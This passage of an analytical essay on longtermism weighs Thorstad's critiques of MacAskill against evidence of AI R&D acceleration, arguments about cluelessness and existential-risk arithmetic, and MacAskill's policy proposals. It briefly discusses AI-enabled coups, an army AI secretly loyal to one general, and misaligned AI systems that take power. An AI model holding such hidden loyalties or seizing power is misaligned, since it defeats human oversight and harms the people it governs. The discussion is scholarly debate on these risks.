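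Evidence from late 2026 poses a difficulty for Thorstad's critique. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined research at the AI company Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

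The blogger nostalgebraist offers one such interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. On an index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had one speed-up, so Anthropic may simply have benefited later from reasoning training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures shows none.

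A second piece of evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of its models' prediction errors in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

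gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for this apparently dramatic break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of ordinary research produced results all at once. The earlier flat stretch is also misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score similarly despite almost three years of rapid progress between them. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, which the measure leaves out, as Kaplan (2026) also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

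Thorstad can still point to bottlenecks. In METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research, because other steps, perhaps including judgement, may not have sped up as much. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on AI's research abilities, included a task in which models designed new evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, even as models kept improving exponentially on work that a computer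 can check.

On balance, this evidence should make people less confident that diminishing returns will keep AI progress slow. It does not establish the singularity hypothesis, because a doubled pace is far short of an explosion and a one-off gain could explain some of the increase. A second and third doubling, with no new training method to explain them, would count heavily against Thorstad.

Even that would not settle the hazard rate. Rapid progress could help one group get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, and Finnveden and colleagues add that it would give rulers a motive to entrench themselves, because wars and shifts of power might also come much faster. But the same turmoil would make a new regime's first decades its most dangerous, and it would have to survive them with AI systems that nobody had yet tested for a century, let alone a million years.

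## Can people today predictably improve so distant a future?

MacAskill uses the abolition of slavery to show that history could have gone otherwise. In *The Long, Long, Long Run*, a review for the journal Democracy, Reich and Manuali point out that this does not show that anyone can steer history. History might be easy to change because people can shape it on purpose, or because it is full of randomness. If randomness is the reason, people would change history all the time without getting what they wanted.

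In her review of *What We Owe the Future* in the magazine Asterisk, Kelsey Piper asks what share of the people who tried to affect the long-term future succeeded. She accepts the founding of the United States as a success, but wants to know how many other people founded governments with similar hopes and failed, and how many founded institutions that outlived them but came to hold quite different values. MacAskill lists only successes, so his examples don't show how often such attempts succeed.

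### Washing out and cluelessness

An act's expected long-run effects "wash out" when its possible benefits and harms largely cancel. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into her chief opponent. Long-run effects may be hard to judge even in hindsight. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed Western civilisation, but it is still unclear whether for better or worse.

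Thorstad thinks that someone who knows nothing about an act's long-run value should start with probabilities that are symmetric around zero. If a forecast then says the act will do a lot of good, how far they should move depends on how noisy such forecasts are. In a model he takes from Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, they should multiply the forecast by

D = 1 / (1 + σ²(error) / σ²(prior)),

where σ²(error) is the variance of the forecast's error and σ²(prior) is the variance of the values they thought possible beforehand. If the error variance is 99 times the prior variance, D is 0.01, and they should treat a forecast of 1,000 units of benefit as worth 10.

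Thorstad gives three reasons to think the noise is severe. The few studies of forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead show mixed results, and he knows of none that test forecasts over centuries outside a few narrow sciences. Most professional forecasters refuse to predict that far ahead. And overall value depends on many things, such as health, population and freedom, so it is harder to predict than any one of them.

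If an action's long-term effects wash out, they still have an expected value, though a small one. Cluelessness can be worse, because a clueless person may have serious reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them, so even a probability of 50% would be falsely precise.

Suppose a campaign has a 50.5% chance of raising the probability of a good lock-in by one in a million, and a 49.5% chance of lowering it by the same amount. The expected net gain is (0.505 − 0.495) × 0.000001, or one in a hundred million. If 8 trillion people are still to come, an expected 80,000 more of them will live under good values. That number would be 8 million if the campaigners were sure of the direction, so uncertainty removes 99% of the expected benefit. The remaining benefit is still very large for one campaign, which is why washing out alone does not worry longtermists very much.

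The trouble is how little it takes to reverse the result:

| Chance that the campaign helps | Expected gain, 8 trillion future people | Expected gain, 8 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 800,000 | 800 million |
| 50.5% | 80,000 | 80 million |
| 49.5% | −80,000 | −80 million |
| 45% | −800,000 | −800 million |

Raising the stakes makes the figures in every row larger but doesn't help the campaigners find out which row they are in. To tell a 50.5% success rate from a coin toss by track record alone, they would need to see roughly 40,000 such campaigns play out, and nobody has seen even one.

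Thorstad thinks this kind of uncertainty matters little in everyday life, because the expected near-term effects of an act usually outweigh the long-term ones. That reasoning doesn't help people who expect AGI to lock in the world's values. If the stakes are as high as they believe, a campaign's benefits to people alive now will not make up for pushing the long-term future in the wrong direction.

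### How often do long-run effects dominate?

Thorstad released the first version of *The scope of longtermism* in June 2021, more than a year before MacAskill's book came out, so it is not a reply to the book. He argues that what he calls "swamping" strong longtermism is false of most decisions. This is the claim that the best available option is nearly the best for the very long-run future, and that its expected long-term benefits are larger than the expected short-term effects of any alternative.

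Besides washing out, Thorstad has another reason for doubting that people can predictably improve the distant future. The probability of a long-run effect may fall faster than its size grows, which he calls rapid diminution. For example, if an act's long-run effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved, the chance of saving more than fifty is below one in a million. Enormous effects are then possible but add almost nothing to the act's expected value.

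Thorstad relies mainly on negative results from persistence studies, the literature that MacAskill left out of his book. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, yet half a century later economists found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least damaged areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

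This is good evidence about ordinary acts, but much weaker about lock-in. People rebuilt the bombed cities because they wanted to and nobody stopped them. MacAskill worries that a regime with AGI could stop that kind of recovery, and data from a world without AGI cannot show whether he is right.

Thorstad's third reason is that people can choose only among options they know about. Perhaps saving the sight of seventeen particular children on exactly the right days would change the course of history, but a donor with $5,000 has no way of finding those children. The donor is choosing among half a dozen blindness charities, and probably none of them has long-run effects that far outweigh the rest.

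Thorstad does allow exceptions, such as the Space Guard Survey, which the US Congress funded in the 1990s. For $70 million, it has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Thorstad puts the cost at about $7 per future life saved, on a low estimate of 10 trillion future lives. This figure seems to be a mistake. Impacts of this size happen about once in 6,000 centuries, and he assumes a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected one would cause extinction. Together, these figures imply about 1,700 lives saved, or $42,000 each, whereas he says the best conventional charities save a life for several thousand dollars. The survey is therefore more cost-effective than those charities only if the future population is at least around ten times his low estimate. His estimates go up to 10^55, so the survey probably still qualifies as an exception, but not on the conservative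 assumptions he meant to use.

The survey qualifies as an exception because extinction is certain to last, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and the only question of value is whether it is good for humanity to continue. Lock-in would also last a long time if the technical case for it is right, but the evidence is poor because nobody has observed a lock-in. It also raises more questions of value: which values would win, who would enforce them, and whether people would otherwise have corrected them.

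Efforts to influence AI can also backfire. Thorstad notes that effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. In late 2023 the longtermists on its board lost their seats after a dispute with the company. The effective altruists' money may have helped build the dangerous systems they feared.

None of this refutes MacAskill's book, which does not defend strong longtermism. Someone could accept Thorstad's whole paper and still think that preventing an AI-backed dictatorship is one of the exceptions, like tracking asteroids, though Thorstad would ask them to show that it is.

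### Three mistakes about extinction, applied to lock-in

*Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, another of Thorstad's papers, summarized in a forum post, argues that longtermists inflate the value of preventing extinction. They often calculate the benefit of a small cut in cumulative risk, the total risk that humanity dies out before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. But to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep its risk of extinction below about two in a million per century for ten million centuries, and nobody alive today can control the risk for that long. By comparison, Toby Ord puts this century's existential risk at about one in six.

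The same problem arises for anyone trying to prevent a bad lock-in. Suppose that every century carries a 10% chance of permanent tyranny. A free world would then stay free for nine centuries on average. Eliminating the risk in this century would raise that average to ten. The gain would be one century at any other level of risk too, so long as the risk stays constant.

This poses a difficulty for MacAskill's morally exploratory world, because a world that keeps its options open could still choose a bad one. His argument depends on the risk falling over time, as it would if each period of reflection made the next one safer.

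Thorstad's second complaint is that longtermists ignore background risk. Preventing a pandemic is worth less if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. This objection applies only partly to lock-in. A high background risk does reduce what is at stake, because extinction would end any locked-in regime, good or bad. But a regime of well-protected AI systems could survive many disasters that would kill humans.

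The third mistake is to assume, as longtermists tend to, that people will fill whatever space is available. Most demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking by about 2100. A projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears gives no more than about 30 billion future people, even at its most optimistic birth rate. With that figure, the campaign in my table would help 300 people instead of 80,000. The objection applies to lock-in as much as to extinction if future people are biological humans. But MacAskill expects almost all of them to be digital, and we can't infer much from birth rates about how many copies of a program someone will run.

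### Is a 1% chance enough?

Longtermists have a general reply to arguments like these. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever make extinction risk negligible, and a 10% chance that we would survive long enough to do so after escaping one catastrophe. Together these make preventing a catastrophe a hundred times less valuable. But even a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people amounts to 10^48 happy people in expectation, so dividing by a hundred hardly matters.

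Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even if you are 99% confident in a model on which little is at stake, the remaining 1% can still dominate the expected value. Thorstad had called the evidence for a future fall in existential risk "inconclusive", but Chappell replies that a modest credence in such a fall is enough.

In a December 2025 post on what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", Thorstad replied that longtermists assign these modest credences without arguing for them. Anyone can invent a scenario with huge stakes, such as a dictator named Carol who tortures everyone for aeons, and we don't give that scenario a 1% probability. There are countless rival stories about the far future, and since they cannot all be true, most must have tiny probabilities. The longtermist story also requires risk to be very high now, drop by four or five orders of magnitude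 within a few centuries, and stay low for perhaps a million years or more.

He adds that repeating the gambit keeps shrinking the expected value. Each 1% credence divides it by 100. If the campaign in my table depended on two independent assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being true, its expected benefit would fall from 80,000 people to 8. An estimate that starts at 10^52 people would still be huge after many such discounts, so the strength of this objection depends largely on whether we should take that number seriously.

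In the comments, Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was explaining how expected value works, not trying to persuade people who think the probability is negligible. He also finds a future fall in risk far more credible than Thorstad's silly scenarios. That seems right, since people want to avoid disasters and will work to do so, whereas nobody is working to bring about the Carol scenario.

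Risk also need not fall as suddenly as Thorstad suggests. A commenter on Chappell's post observed that it could fall in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. If it were 10% in the first century, it would be 5% in the second and 1% in the tenth, and humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years.

So Chappell is right about the arithmetic. But he makes an exception for cases where an equally credible scenario reverses the stakes, and such scenarios are easy to find for lock-in. One is Hanson's fear that a world authority would freeze values. Another is that a country racing to keep AGI from dictators might produce a dictator of its own.

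Chappell also responds to the worry about cluelessness. If you give some credence to the view that we are clueless and some to the view that good government and education tend to have good long-run effects, he thinks only the second should affect your decision. Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting on the post, accepts this if cluelessness just means that effects fade to an expected value of zero, but rejects it if cluelessness means you cannot settle on a single expected value.

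The campaign example shows why. Suppose you can only say that its chance of helping is between 45% and 55%, so the expected benefit is between −800,000 and 800,000 people. If you then give 10% credence to a view on which it helps 80,000, the range becomes −712,000 to 728,000. The midpoint is slightly higher, but you still don't know whether to run the campaign.

### What should anyone do?

Piper thinks MacAskill's practical advice is "disappointingly scant". He recommends voting, being a "moral weirdo" and working in effective altruism, and she cannot see how these would produce the rare, lasting changes he describes earlier in the book. Plant similarly complains that war, pandemics and AI already threaten people alive today, so it is unclear what longtermism would add.

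In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would then gain 2% of the best feasible future's value (20% × 10%), while making the future as good as possible if we survive would gain 72% (80% × 90%). Work on the future's quality could therefore be 36 times harder to make progress on and still be equally worthwhile. MacAskill considers the difficulty of making progress the strongest argument against this work, so he is not confident that it should take priority over work on survival.

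His proposals are in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). They include:

- training AI to refuse to help with coups, and buying military AI from several suppliers;
- giving major new laws and institutions an expiry date, so that each generation has to renew them;
- making any claim to resources outside the solar system depend on international agreement;
- slowing an intelligence explosion, possibly by first securing a lead over rival countries;
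- working out what rights digital minds should have before companies get used to owning them.

MacAskill warns that many of his ideas may be misguided or even harmful. They are still an improvement on the book, because people can now examine them one at a time.

The case for coup prevention looks strongest, because it is hard to think of a plausible future that goes better because an army's AI was secretly loyal to one general. Expiry dates have a precedent in Intelsat, the international satellite project, whose founders began with interim agreements and replaced them nine years later. Expiry dates would help us undo even mistakes we cannot predict, but would also give a would-be autocrat regular chances to let good protections lapse.

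Securing a lead is much riskier. MacAskill suggests export controls on chips, but Thorstad thinks longtermist lobbying for such controls may already have worsened relations between the US and China. MacAskill acknowledges that some of his measures could feed an arms race, and that a single leading project might gain dangerous amounts of power. Trying to secure a lead could easily be a 49.5% case.

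The proposals that would most clearly improve the distant future tend to be the ones that least need a longtermist justification. People alive today, for example, already have strong reasons to oppose a coup. Reich and Manuali make this point about the book's priorities in general. Longtermism makes more difference to the rules for distant star systems, which hardly anyone would otherwise worry about, but we know much less about what good rules for them would be.

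Plant also asks why we should expect to succeed when he can find no convincing example of anyone shaping the far future before. He suspects the claim that AGI makes our time unique is special pleading, and notes that MacAskill has elsewhere argued against the idea that we live at the most pivotal time in history. Longtermists have replied that hardly anyone deliberately tried to influence the far future until recently, and that humanity now has technologies that could destroy it. They add that if the pivotal time comes later, we can prepare by saving money and building a movement.

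This explains why there are so few past successes, but it gives no reason to expect future ones. Waiting is also difficult because a fund or movement would have to keep its purpose for centuries, and Piper's question about institutions that drift from their founders' values applies to longtermist institutions too.

Piper disagrees with MacAskill most deeply about AI. She thinks we are more likely to fail because we don't know how to give AI systems the goals we want than because we choose bad goals. If so, improving human values now would do little for the far future, since the AI systems in charge would not share them. MacAskill's newer proposals partly answer this objection. He wants developers to give AI good values as well as make it controllable, so that even an AI that took power might leave humans a flourishing society on Earth. But developers who cannot give an AI the goals they want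 would also struggle to give it good values.
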